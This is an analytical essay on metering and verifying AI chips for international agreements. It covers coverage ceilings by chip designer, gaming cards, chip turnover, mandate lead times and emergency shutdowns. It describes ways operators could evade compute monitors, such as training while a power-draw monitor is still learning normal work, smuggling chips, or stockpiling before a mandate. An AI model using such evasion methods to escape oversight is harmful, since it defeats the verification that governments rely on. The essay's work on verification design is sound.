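Having working meters on 90% of the world's AI compute may not be enough for a government worried about secret projects. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's total at over 15 million H100-equivalents. Even 99.9% coverage would leave about 15,000 of those without meters, almost as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

### Three possible targets

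The simplest target is a share of world compute, which is what "coverage" has meant so far. It suits rules about the overall balance between countries, such as a limit on how much AI work each can run.

A treaty on leading models might aim at the largest clusters instead, for example by requiring a meter on every chip in the world's ten biggest AI data centres. Chips scattered among thousands of small offices would matter much less, because training a leading model on them would be very hard.

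A government could also cap the absolute amount of AI compute without the feature. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements on AI, describes a threshold of this kind, the amount of compute above which someone could break the agreement. Inspectors would have to verify all compute above it. A cap can apply to the whole world, each owner or each site. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has drafted a treaty that would cap each unregistered cluster at 16 H100-equivalents, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

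A feature can meet one of these targets and miss the others. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five put meters on every chip they owned, the meters would cover most of the world's AI compute, but not the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX. More than 4 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would have no meters, enough for over 40 clusters of 100,000.

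Suppose only the leading AI labs use meters, and they put them on every chip they use. This would cover all their training clusters, but probably less than half of the world's AI compute, because Epoch AI thinks most of it likely doesn't go to those labs. That could change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

New chips should reach the largest clusters first. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the supply of chips is growing. If this continues, a site that holds the record when the first chips with meters go on sale will have about a third of the record capacity a year later, and less than a tenth after two years. Anyone who wants to break the record will have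 to buy mostly new chips. They could still buy them from a designer outside the mandate, or train one model across several smaller sites.

A cap is the hardest target to meet and to check. Sixteen H100s in standard servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home electric-car chargers, and make up only about a millionth of the world's AI compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such a small fraction could fall within the margin of error of some verification methods, so a fixed cap gets harder to check as the total grows.

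### The limit set by jurisdiction

A mandate covers only the chips that its authors have power over. If it reaches a share c of new supply, coverage can never exceed c, however long governments wait. Multiplying the turnover formula by c gives:

coverage = c × (1 − g<sup>−T</sup>) ÷ (1 − g<sup>−L</sup>)

As before, g is the yearly growth factor of supply, T is the number of years since the feature arrived, and L is the life of a chip. The formula assumes that c stays the same, so supply inside and outside the mandate grows equally fast.

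With supply growing 2.5-fold a year and chips lasting six years, a mandate that applies to all new chips covers 90% of AI compute in 2.5 years. If it applies to 95% of new chips, this takes about 3.1 years, or 3.2 if old chips never retire. If it applies to 85%, coverage never reaches 90%.

The data-visualisation site Voronoi published estimates of shipments by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025. The table adds up their shares and applies the formula, assuming the shares stay constant.

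| Designer | Shipments (H100-equivalents) | Share | Ceiling if the mandate reaches this designer and all those above | Time to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% | 66% | Never |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | 87% | Never |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | 92% | 3.9 years |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | 97% | 2.8 years |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | 100% | 2.5 years |

An agreement with NVIDIA and Google alone would therefore fall short of 90%. A mandate on all four American designers could reach 90% fairly quickly, but it would have to cover chips that a company makes for itself. A rule that applies only to chip sales might miss much of Google's supply, because Google designs its own chips and was their only direct customer until 2026. Largely because of those chips, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025.

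These shares are of computing power. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimates that NVIDIA accounts for about half of the world's installed AI chips but as much as two-thirds of their computing power.

The five-company total also leaves out most Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei supplied about 812,000 of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese makers delivered. If the rest are about as powerful as Huawei's, Chinese designs make up roughly 6% of world supply, and a mandate on the American designers could cover at most 94%. The Chinese share may be shrinking. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of NVIDIA's 23 million. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028.

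A law that applies according to where chips are used can cover much less of the world's AI compute than one that applies to chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Chip Security Act exempts chips inside the United States, so at those shares it could cover at most 28% of supply, and less in practice because it doesn't apply to chips that China makes for itself. A treaty that covered every chip in the United States and China, but none elsewhere, would cover about 82%. Governments that want 90% coverage would do better to regulate designers.

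No government can require a country that makes its own chips to build a governance feature into them. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that such a country could start making chips without the feature, so they expect governments to renegotiate continually which chips need it.

### Whether gaming cards count

Consumer graphics cards can also run AI, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its sales figures. There seems to be no published estimate of their share of the world's AI compute, so their effect on the ceiling can only be illustrated.

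Companies shipped 11.8 million separate graphics cards in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *Sluggish PC Segment Sees Discrete GPUs Decline By 0.6%*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. If one card in ten was that powerful, the quarter's sales added about 390,000 H100-equivalents, more than AMD's AI chips added in the previous quarter. Counting those cards would lower the ceiling for the American designers from 94% to 87%, making 90% coverage impossible. A year later, if card sales were flat and AI chip supply had grown 2.5-fold, the cards would be about 3% of supply and the ceiling would be back above 90%.

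Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt gaming cards. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice a state or large company using the cards on a large scale, and that training a very powerful model across many home computers will probably never be feasible.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a less reassuring paper from IAPS, estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips, which would train large models three to five times as fast. IAPS concludes that such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but could not keep up with the most advanced models.

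The exemption is therefore reasonable if governments care about the largest clusters, but much harder to defend under a low cap. About 48 high-end gaming cards match the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow, so enforcing that limit strictly would require knowing who had bought a few dozen gaming cards.

### How delay enlarges the uncovered pool

O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay enlarges the pool of ungoverned chips. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, each year of delay multiplies that pool by 2.5. Starting from 15 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, the pool would reach about 590 million by January 2030 and 1.5 billion by January 2031. If the first meters went on sale in January 2031 instead of January 2030, coverage would still reach 90% two and a half years after sales began. A government that looked only at the share covered would see a one-year delay in reaching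 its target, but the amount of compute still uncovered at that point would be 2.5 times as large.

The argument depends on growth. If supply were flat and retirements matched purchases, the pool would stay the same size, and a year's delay would push back coverage by only a year.

The share matters more when the danger comes from relative strength. A country that secretly wants to overtake its treaty partners needs computing power comparable to theirs, and it won't get that from 5% of the world's total, however large the total is. When a dangerous project needs a fixed amount of compute, the pool matters more. If 100,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train a model that can help design a pathogen, they are dangerous even though they are only 0.01% of the world's supply.

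Aarne and Petrie argue that owners of most of the world's compute will have better models than anyone using the remaining pool, and can use those models to build defences. They conclude that governing the moving frontier will probably be enough. Their argument seems more convincing for cyberattacks, where defenders can find and patch flaws quickly, than for a pandemic, where people still have to make and distribute vaccines.

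### Cheaper performance

A fixed amount of compute also becomes more useful over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Earlier Epoch AI estimates, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task.

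These figures measure the cost of using a finished model, not the compute needed to train one. The cost can also fall because newer chips are more efficient or because sellers accept lower profits, and neither makes an old H100 more capable. But some of the fall comes from better software and from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and those improvements do help the owner of an old chip.

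Training may follow a similar path at a different speed. If, for illustration, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for three months today would need about 1,200 for the same period four years from now. A worldwide cap of 100,000 that allowed one such project today would then allow about 80. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep the same protection, but covering the largest clusters would still include whoever was training the most advanced models.

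### Whether it is enough to govern new chips

Gomes is less worried about old chips in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which argues against simply restricting access to downloadable models. Gomes accepts that much of the world's compute will lack hardware controls for a long transition period, but considers this a real limitation, not a fatal one, because governments need only control "the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". Gomes cites as precedents the phase-out of leaded petrol and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that ended production of the gases that damage the ozone layer. Both set strict standards for new production and gave old products years to disappear.

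Those precedents fit some dangers from AI better than others. Every refrigerator that leaks ozone-damaging gas does a little harm, so replacing most of them prevents most of the damage. But a single AI project could do enormous harm even if every other project followed the rules.

Suppose every new chip had come with a meter since the beginning of 2026, when existing unmetered chips amounted to 15 million H100-equivalents. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips last six years, metered chips would supply 99.4% of AI compute five years later. But about 60% of the unmetered compute, or 9 million H100-equivalents, would still be running, because most of it was only a year or two old when the mandate began. That is enough for 90 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Under these assumptions, the last unmetered chips would retire six years after the mandate began, but in reality some would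 last longer.

Controlling new chips is therefore enough to cover a high share of the world's AI compute, and probably the largest clusters. But for about five years, it barely affects a project that needs a fixed amount of compute from old chips.

Governments could manage the old chips in other ways. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by registration, random inspections and limits on how many old chips anyone can connect. Owners could also send some chips back for a retrofit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. It also lists tracking existing chips among the measures that need substantial work in advance.

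Aarne and Petrie expect a census to find nearly all data-centre chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them. If the five biggest owners declared all their chips and a census found 95% of the rest, about 220,000 of the original 15 million H100-equivalents would be missing. Those could supply two large clusters, but someone would first have to gather them from many owners without attracting attention. The clusters would also need a lot of electricity, since 100,000 H100s in standard servers draw about 128 megawatts, not counting the power needed to cool the building.

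Smuggled chips could make that 95% figure too optimistic. About 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their owners have good reason to keep them out of a census. Unless China took part, inspectors might never see many of the chips that worry them most.

### Buyers who avoid covered chips

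A mandate may also reduce the share of compute it can cover if buyers turn to chips without the feature. China's reaction to the H20, a Hopper chip that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with American export rules, is a well-known recent case. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington had agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote control.

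Suspicion that the H20 had tracking features was enough to cause a dispute, even though no law required such features at the time and the regulator did not publish evidence that the chip had any. NVIDIA has since lost most of its Chinese business. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that NVIDIA's market share there fell to zero in 2026, while Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

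That loss had bigger causes than tracking. American export controls had repeatedly banned NVIDIA's products for China, and Beijing was pushing data centres to buy Chinese chips anyway. The smuggling estimates also suggest that many Chinese buyers still wanted NVIDIA's chips and would take legal risks to get them.

The Clipper chip is an older and clearer example of buyers rejecting a feature. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls while giving government agencies a way to listen in. O'Gara and colleagues note that concerns about privacy and security weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. But the Clipper chip was easy for buyers to do without, unlike the AI chips that AI companies need.

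Several researchers have predicted that buyers will turn to other sources if rules become too strict. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* warns that a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese customers would encourage China to develop its own capabilities and push demand towards less regulated providers. Gomes makes a similar argument about access to AI in general and cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

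Most of this evidence concerns bans, which give buyers no legal way to get a chip. A mandate for meters would let them buy it with conditions. Gomes expects more users to stay within the rules when they have a legal alternative, though some will always try to escape oversight. There is still no direct evidence of how many buyers would leave because of a governance feature alone. NVIDIA's new Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds may eventually provide some.

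For now, buyers who want to avoid covered chips have few alternatives. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up with domestic demand. Epoch AI also calculates that NVIDIA's B300 performs about 3.4 times as many operations per second per dollar as Huawei's leading 2026 chip, assuming the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. The two chips may be about equal in how much data they can move to and from memory per dollar, so the added cost of switching to Huawei could be much smaller for some work, such as generating text with a trained model.

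Buyers could also stock up before a mandate takes effect. Huawei did something similar in 2024 and 2025, when it stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of foreign memory and unfinished chips. A company that expected meters in 2030 could buy extra chips in 2029 and keep them for work it wanted to hide. Those chips would soon fall behind newer ones, which would discourage ordinary companies but matter less to a secret project that needed only a fixed amount of compute.

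## How early a mandate must come

A government can find the latest date for a mandate by counting back from its need date, the date by which it or a treaty would have to rely on the feature:

latest mandate date = need date − (rule-writing + development and design + production ramp + turnover)

The table gives illustrative lead times, in years, for three kinds of feature to reach 90% of the world's AI compute. Each lead time starts at enactment, so it excludes the time a legislature spends on the bill, which is already almost 19 months for the Chip Security Act.

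| Stage | Firmware | Attached hardware | New silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-writing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Development and design | 0.25–0.5 | 1–3 | 1.5–4 |
| Production ramp | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installation or turnover | 0.5–1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **1.75–2.5** | **3.5–5.5** | **5.5–8** |

The latest drafts of the Chip Security Act give Commerce one year for its basic requirement. A rule on meters could easily take longer, because officials would have to write a precise specification instead of choosing among existing methods. The table also assumes that regulators set up their servers and hire staff in the meantime, so activation adds no time.

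### A feature that needs new silicon

The 1.5 to 4 years for development and design is CNAS's estimate of the time needed for adequate security. Here it covers the whole period from the final rule to the first sale. The half-year ramp runs from the first sale until designers have stopped selling chips without the feature and data centres have begun installing chips that have it. Turnover takes 2.5 years if supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips last six years and the mandate reaches every new chip.

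On these assumptions, a law enacted at the end of 2026 would reach 90% coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even in the fast case, the first chips with the feature would go on sale in mid-2029, so NVIDIA's Feynman generation, planned for 2028, would not have it.

The fast case is hard to reconcile with a three-year chip project, because eighteen months before launch designers have finished the logic and are working on the layout. They could meet a rule finalized then only if they had already built the feature from a draft. On the illustrative schedule, a company that waits for the final rule needs 32 to 44 months, even if the security research is complete. That brings the total to 6.7 to 7.7 years.

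If supply is flat, turnover takes 5.4 years instead of 2.5, and the total rises to between 8.4 and 10.9 years. The same law would then reach 90% coverage between spring 2035 and late 2037.

The lead time also depends heavily on the target share of AI compute. Reaching 50% would take nine months of turnover, for a total of 3.75 to 6.25 years. Reaching 99% would take about 4.7 years of turnover, for a total of 7.7 to 10.2 years. If the mandate covered only 95% of new chips, reaching 90% would take about eight months longer than the table shows.

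### Features that can reach existing chips

The firmware column uses Petrie's estimate of three to six months for a firmware off-switch and assumes that owners need another six to twelve months to install it. It counts only chips with the circuits the firmware needs. At the current growth rate, chips sold since the start of 2025 would supply 98% of AI compute by the start of 2029. If all of those chips can run the firmware, and the owners of about 92% of that compute install it, coverage would reach 90%. Location verification might reach 90% this way, but a secure meter probably couldn't, because today's chips lack some of the protection it needs.

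The estimate of one to three years to develop attached hardware comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. It may already include some installation, so the total could be slightly too long. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is similarly optimistic, concluding that verifying AI work in data centres appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines narrow-purpose hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks without exposing secrets.

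Some attached hardware never touches the chip's circuits. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (idling and running finished AI models), then tested whether it could detect training, which was prohibited, from the current alone. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and permitted work in another test, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

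This method needs no help from the chip's designer, but it is still at the laboratory stage. Kimpson recorded only 23.4 hours of current, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An operator who secretly ran training while the monitor was still learning to recognize permitted work could also run later training without setting off an alarm.

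One year may be enough to install the part worldwide. At two hours per eight-chip server, 15 million chips would take 3.75 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,900 people. If new servers came with the part already fitted, they would supply 60% of AI compute after a year at the current growth rate, so technicians would have to reach only three-quarters of the rest to bring coverage to 90%. Getting permission to enter the buildings may be harder than finding the technicians.

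### The latest mandate dates

The next table applies these totals to four need dates, each on 1 January. The earlier date in each cell allows for the slowest stages, and the later one works only if every stage goes quickly.

| Feature | Needed in 2028 | Needed in 2030 | Needed in 2035 | Needed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Jul 2025–Apr 2026 | Jul 2027–Apr 2028 | Jul 2032–Apr 2033 | Jul 2037–Apr 2038 |
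| Attached hardware | Jul 2022–Jul 2024 | Jul 2024–Jul 2026 | Jul 2029–Jul 2031 | Jul 2034–Jul 2036 |
| New silicon, growing supply | Jan 2020–Jul 2022 | Jan 2022–Jul 2024 | Jan 2027–Jul 2029 | Jan 2032–Jul 2034 |
| New silicon, flat supply | Feb 2017–Aug 2019 | Feb 2019–Aug 2021 | Feb 2024–Aug 2026 | Feb 2029–Aug 2031 |

An ordinary law can no longer deliver any of these features by 2028. By 2030, it could deliver only firmware, because the deadline for mandating attached hardware passed in July 2026.

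A decision now makes the most difference in the 2035 column. A law enacted in December 2026 would get new silicon to 90% coverage in time even if every stage were slow, as long as supply kept growing. Waiting until 2030 would be too late even if every stage were fast. If supply is flat by the time the feature arrives, the last date to enact the law was August 2026.

The 2040 column leaves plenty of time only if governments in the 2030s can still impose a rule on nearly every new chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this power depends on how few companies can make advanced chips, and that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them. A law passed in 2033 could therefore be early enough for the 2040 schedule but fail to cover the chips that mattered.

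### Why another estimate is longer

The early-2026 essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* makes a similar calculation and gets longer times. It estimates that fully tamper-proof features would take 6 to 12 years, with 3 to 7 for development and 3 to 5 to replace the chips in major data centres. Retrofitted, tamper-evident features would take 3 to 8 years, with 1 to 4 for development and 2 to 4 for deployment. Policy adds about a year to each estimate, so the totals comparable with those above are 7 to 13 years and 4 to 9 years.

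For new silicon, the upper ends of the two ranges differ by five years. Development accounts for three of those years, because the essay's figure is for chips that can withstand a state's attacks, whereas CNAS's four years are for adequate security. Which figure applies depends on whether a treaty needs tamper-proof chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it doesn't. A state's laboratory could break into a single chip, but breaking into thousands would be implausibly expensive, so it may be enough that each attack leaves evidence. This works only if inspectors are allowed in to find that evidence. If states refuse inspections, the essay's longer range is the better guide.

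Most of the remaining difference comes from turnover. The essay assumes that the world's stock of AI compute grows 1.65-fold a year and that major data centres mostly use chips less than four years old. It then asks how long chipmakers would need to produce as much new compute as the whole old stock:

2 × 1.65<sup>4</sup> = 1.65<sup>y</sup>, so y = 5.4 years

Subtracting the four years it took to build the old stock leaves 1.4 years, when new chips would supply a little over half of the total. The essay raises the figure to 3 to 5 years to allow for slower production, delivery and installation. That range is about right for a higher target of 90% coverage. With the essay's growth rate, the turnover formula gives 90% coverage after 3.0 years if chips last four years, and after 3.9 if they last six. The figure of 2.5 years is shorter mainly because it uses Epoch AI's newer estimate of 2.5-fold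 growth.

The essay's range for retrofits is longer mostly because it allows 2 to 4 years for deployment, an estimate whose source is unconfirmed. The essay also stresses that all its dates are feasible rather than likely, and the same is true of the dates in the tables here.

### Current forecasts and the need date

Recent forecasts put very capable AI well before most of these features could arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical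 rate and that AI had caused most of the speedup.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also moved his forecast earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil doubts that AI systems working with a fixed amount of compute would keep speeding up their own improvement for long. Even so, he sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

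In the table, a need date of 2028 makes every ordinary mandate too late. Using Erdil's median as the need date would allow a law on new silicon to wait until at least 2032, but that may be too long. These forecasts are of what AI will be able to do, whereas a need date is when a government has to rely on a feature. AI could help someone build a biological weapon long before it can do every job, so the need date may come years before full automation. A median is also a poor deadline, because a forecaster who gives 2040 as the median for full automation thinks there is an even chance that it happens sooner.

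The need date can also depend on politics. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' intervention, but the agreement delays it until 2040. Verification is needed from 2029 for as long as the agreement lasts. Chips with new circuits that reached 90% coverage in 2033 would miss the start but could still help to enforce the agreement for seven years.

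That scenario also needs more than 90% coverage. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, points out that the plan calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that many of the systems it needs don't exist yet. Normal chip turnover alone would be too slow to reach that coverage, so the plan depends on retrofits.

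Forecasts can also change much faster than chip projects can. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A government that waited for forecasters to agree on a date could easily lose more time than the amount by which their forecasts still differed.

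### Stages that can overlap

The totals assume that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. Designers could instead start from a draft rule, which would save about three months under the timetable in the June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act. Starting on the day of enactment would save the whole year and cut the total for new silicon to between 4.5 and 7 years. In either case, the final rule might require something different, and the designers would then have to redo the work, possibly after tape-out.

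Engineers can also do research before there is a law, and some already are. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post from the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s that copies network traffic and repeats some of the computations to check whether the chips' actual work matches what was declared. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed on H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support this kind of work.

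If the research were complete when the rule became final, development and design would take 32 to 44 months, as in an ordinary chip project. That is 4 to 16 months less than CNAS's upper figure of four years. Doing the research early means spending money on features that the law may never require, though flexHEG's funding, for example, has been small so far.

With both kinds of overlap, designers would have a finished specification to work from at enactment. New silicon would then take 5.7 to 6.7 years in total, so a law enacted in December 2026 would reach 90% coverage between autumn 2032 and autumn 2033. The overlap would remove most of the slow cases, but coverage through new silicon would still come well after 2030 because turnover can't start until the chip project is finished.

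A government could also require the features in sequence. The essay on hardware and software recommends starting with firmware, then moving to tamper-evident and finally tamper-proof hardware, with major data centres first. Under a law enacted in December 2026, approximate chip locations could then be available by about 2029 and attached monitors between mid-2030 and mid-2032, while the chip projects continued. Owners would have to pay for monitors that new chips might soon make unnecessary.

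### Emergency measures

In an emergency, a government could raise coverage by removing chips that lack the feature, most quickly by switching them off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 blog post by David (in Somerville), argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the verification tools aren't ready. Once ready, the tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

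Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development that is milder than shutting off the GPUs requires companies to prove how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers. Otherwise a company could do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. So if verification is late, governments lose the milder options first.

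Switching off old chips is less disruptive once new ones are on sale. Suppose the supply of AI compute is growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip sold in the past year has a meter. Metered chips would then supply 60% of AI compute. To reach 90% immediately, owners would have to switch off about 83% of unmetered compute, which is a third of the world's total. The world would still have about 1.7 times as much AI compute after the switch-off as when the meters arrived. Without the switch-off, reaching 90% would take another year and a half of turnover.

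If a shutdown comes before any metered chips exist, they can't soften its effects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes strict limits on AI development. It accepts that the limits would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

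Buying chips back would give owners a reason to cooperate. Paying $10,000 for each of the 15 million H100-equivalents in use at the start of 2026 would have cost governments $150 billion. By January 2030 there could be about 590 million H100-equivalents without meters, and the same budget would pay only about $250 for each. Old chips will be cheaper by then, but a chip shortage would push up their price, and a purchase on this scale would make the shortage worse. Owners with something to hide could refuse to sell.

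The last option is to concentrate uncovered chips at a few sites where inspectors can watch them. The chips could stay in use and no new ones would be needed, so some oversight could begin several years sooner, though inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were computing. Many of the chips may not need to move, since five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. However, AI developers rent many of the chips they use, so a chip's owner may not control it. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel 2026) discusses a forecast that those two companies will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they can outbid everyone else.

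An emergency agreement would be quicker to negotiate and enforce if fewer companies held the chips. But moving the chips to large shared sites would make those sites attractive targets for sabotage, and a host government could seize the chips if the agreement collapsed. Smaller owners would also have to hand over equipment they depend on, and new sites would need power connections that can take years to arrange. Governments that want this option in a crisis would have to choose the sites and agree on the inspectors' powers beforehand.

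## Whether long timelines make early investment more or less worthwhile

Shared sites, inspection powers and new circuits on every chip all cost money long before anyone knows whether there will be an emergency. How much to spend in advance depends on when the emergency might come. Someone with long timelines expects these measures to be needed late, perhaps in the 2040s, which could be a reason either to start early or to wait.

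Long timelines can make early investment more worthwhile in one way and less in another. The later a feature is needed, the more likely it is to be ready in time, but a year's delay also matters less.

### Four investments

"Early investment" can mean paying for four different things, and they do not all keep their value for the same length of time.

| Investment | What it pays for | What is left 20 years later |
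|---|---|---|
| Research | Prototypes, and attempts to break them | Most of the knowledge, but not the prototypes |
| Standards | An agreed specification and people to maintain it | The agreement, if its members keep revising it |
| Installation of dormant features | Extra circuits in every chip sold from then on | Nothing in the first chips, which are scrap |
| Activation | Servers, staff and legal powers to use the readings | Experience of running the system |

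Research and standards are mostly a one-time cost, while installing the feature adds some cost to every chip of every generation, whether or not anyone ever switches it on.

### The case for starting early

The argument for investing more when timelines are long has three premises: governance features take years to spread through the chips in use, there is enough time for that if the features aren't needed until late, and the power to impose them on nearly all new chips may fade before the need is obvious.

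The first premise is well supported, and people were debating what follows from it before the main estimates of lead times appeared. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), put a 60% chance on chipmaking still being centralised if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, arrived before 2030. Campos saw this as an opening for on-chip safety mechanisms. A reader objected that there would not be time to develop the mechanisms, persuade governments to adopt them, put them on the latest chips and then wait the several years those chips would take to make up most of the world's compute. Campos agreed that this was probably true of major hardware changes, but said governments could monitor large training runs without such changes.

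At the current growth rate, new chips reach 50% coverage in about nine months, so "several years" is too long an estimate for that level but about right for 90%. The objection still holds because design takes so long. It also suggests that new chips can help only if timelines are long.

The second premise can hold even if no one is sure that dangerous AI is far off. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce benefits keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline.

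Even forecasters known for short timelines leave some room for slow projects. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening at 28% during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% from January 2033 onwards. New silicon mandated at the end of 2026 would reach 90% coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so on that forecast there was roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching that coverage before such AI arrived. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, has since moved its forecasts earlier, which makes that chance smaller.

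### Is the window closing?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sets out the third premise in most detail in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The power depends on how few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this concentration will last until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. Using CNAS's estimates for development and deployment, Ansari finds that the features a treaty would need most take six to eight years or more. Work begun when the paper appeared in April 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034, or later. Ansari concludes that there is "essentially no margin for delay".

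Others also expect this power to fade. Campos gave a 90% chance that there would be more suppliers of compute if AGI came after 2030. Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls, and might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main source of chips. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the United States and China about equal odds of leading in AI if AI research is not fully automated until 2045.

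The closing dates are the weakest part of Ansari's argument. They mark two scenarios, and Ansari does not derive them from a forecast of chip production. The sources Ansari cites on China disagree widely. One describes Chinese chipmaking as generations behind in key areas, another describes Chinese chips as approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third reports that most assessments put self-sufficiency years or even decades away.

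A rough test is when Chinese designers could supply more than 10% of new AI compute, because a mandate that didn't reach them could then never achieve 90% coverage. Their share was roughly 6% in late 2025. If supply from everyone else grows 2.5-fold a year, Chinese supply would have to grow only slightly faster, about 2.7-fold a year, to reach 10% by the start of 2032, so the pessimistic date is not absurd.

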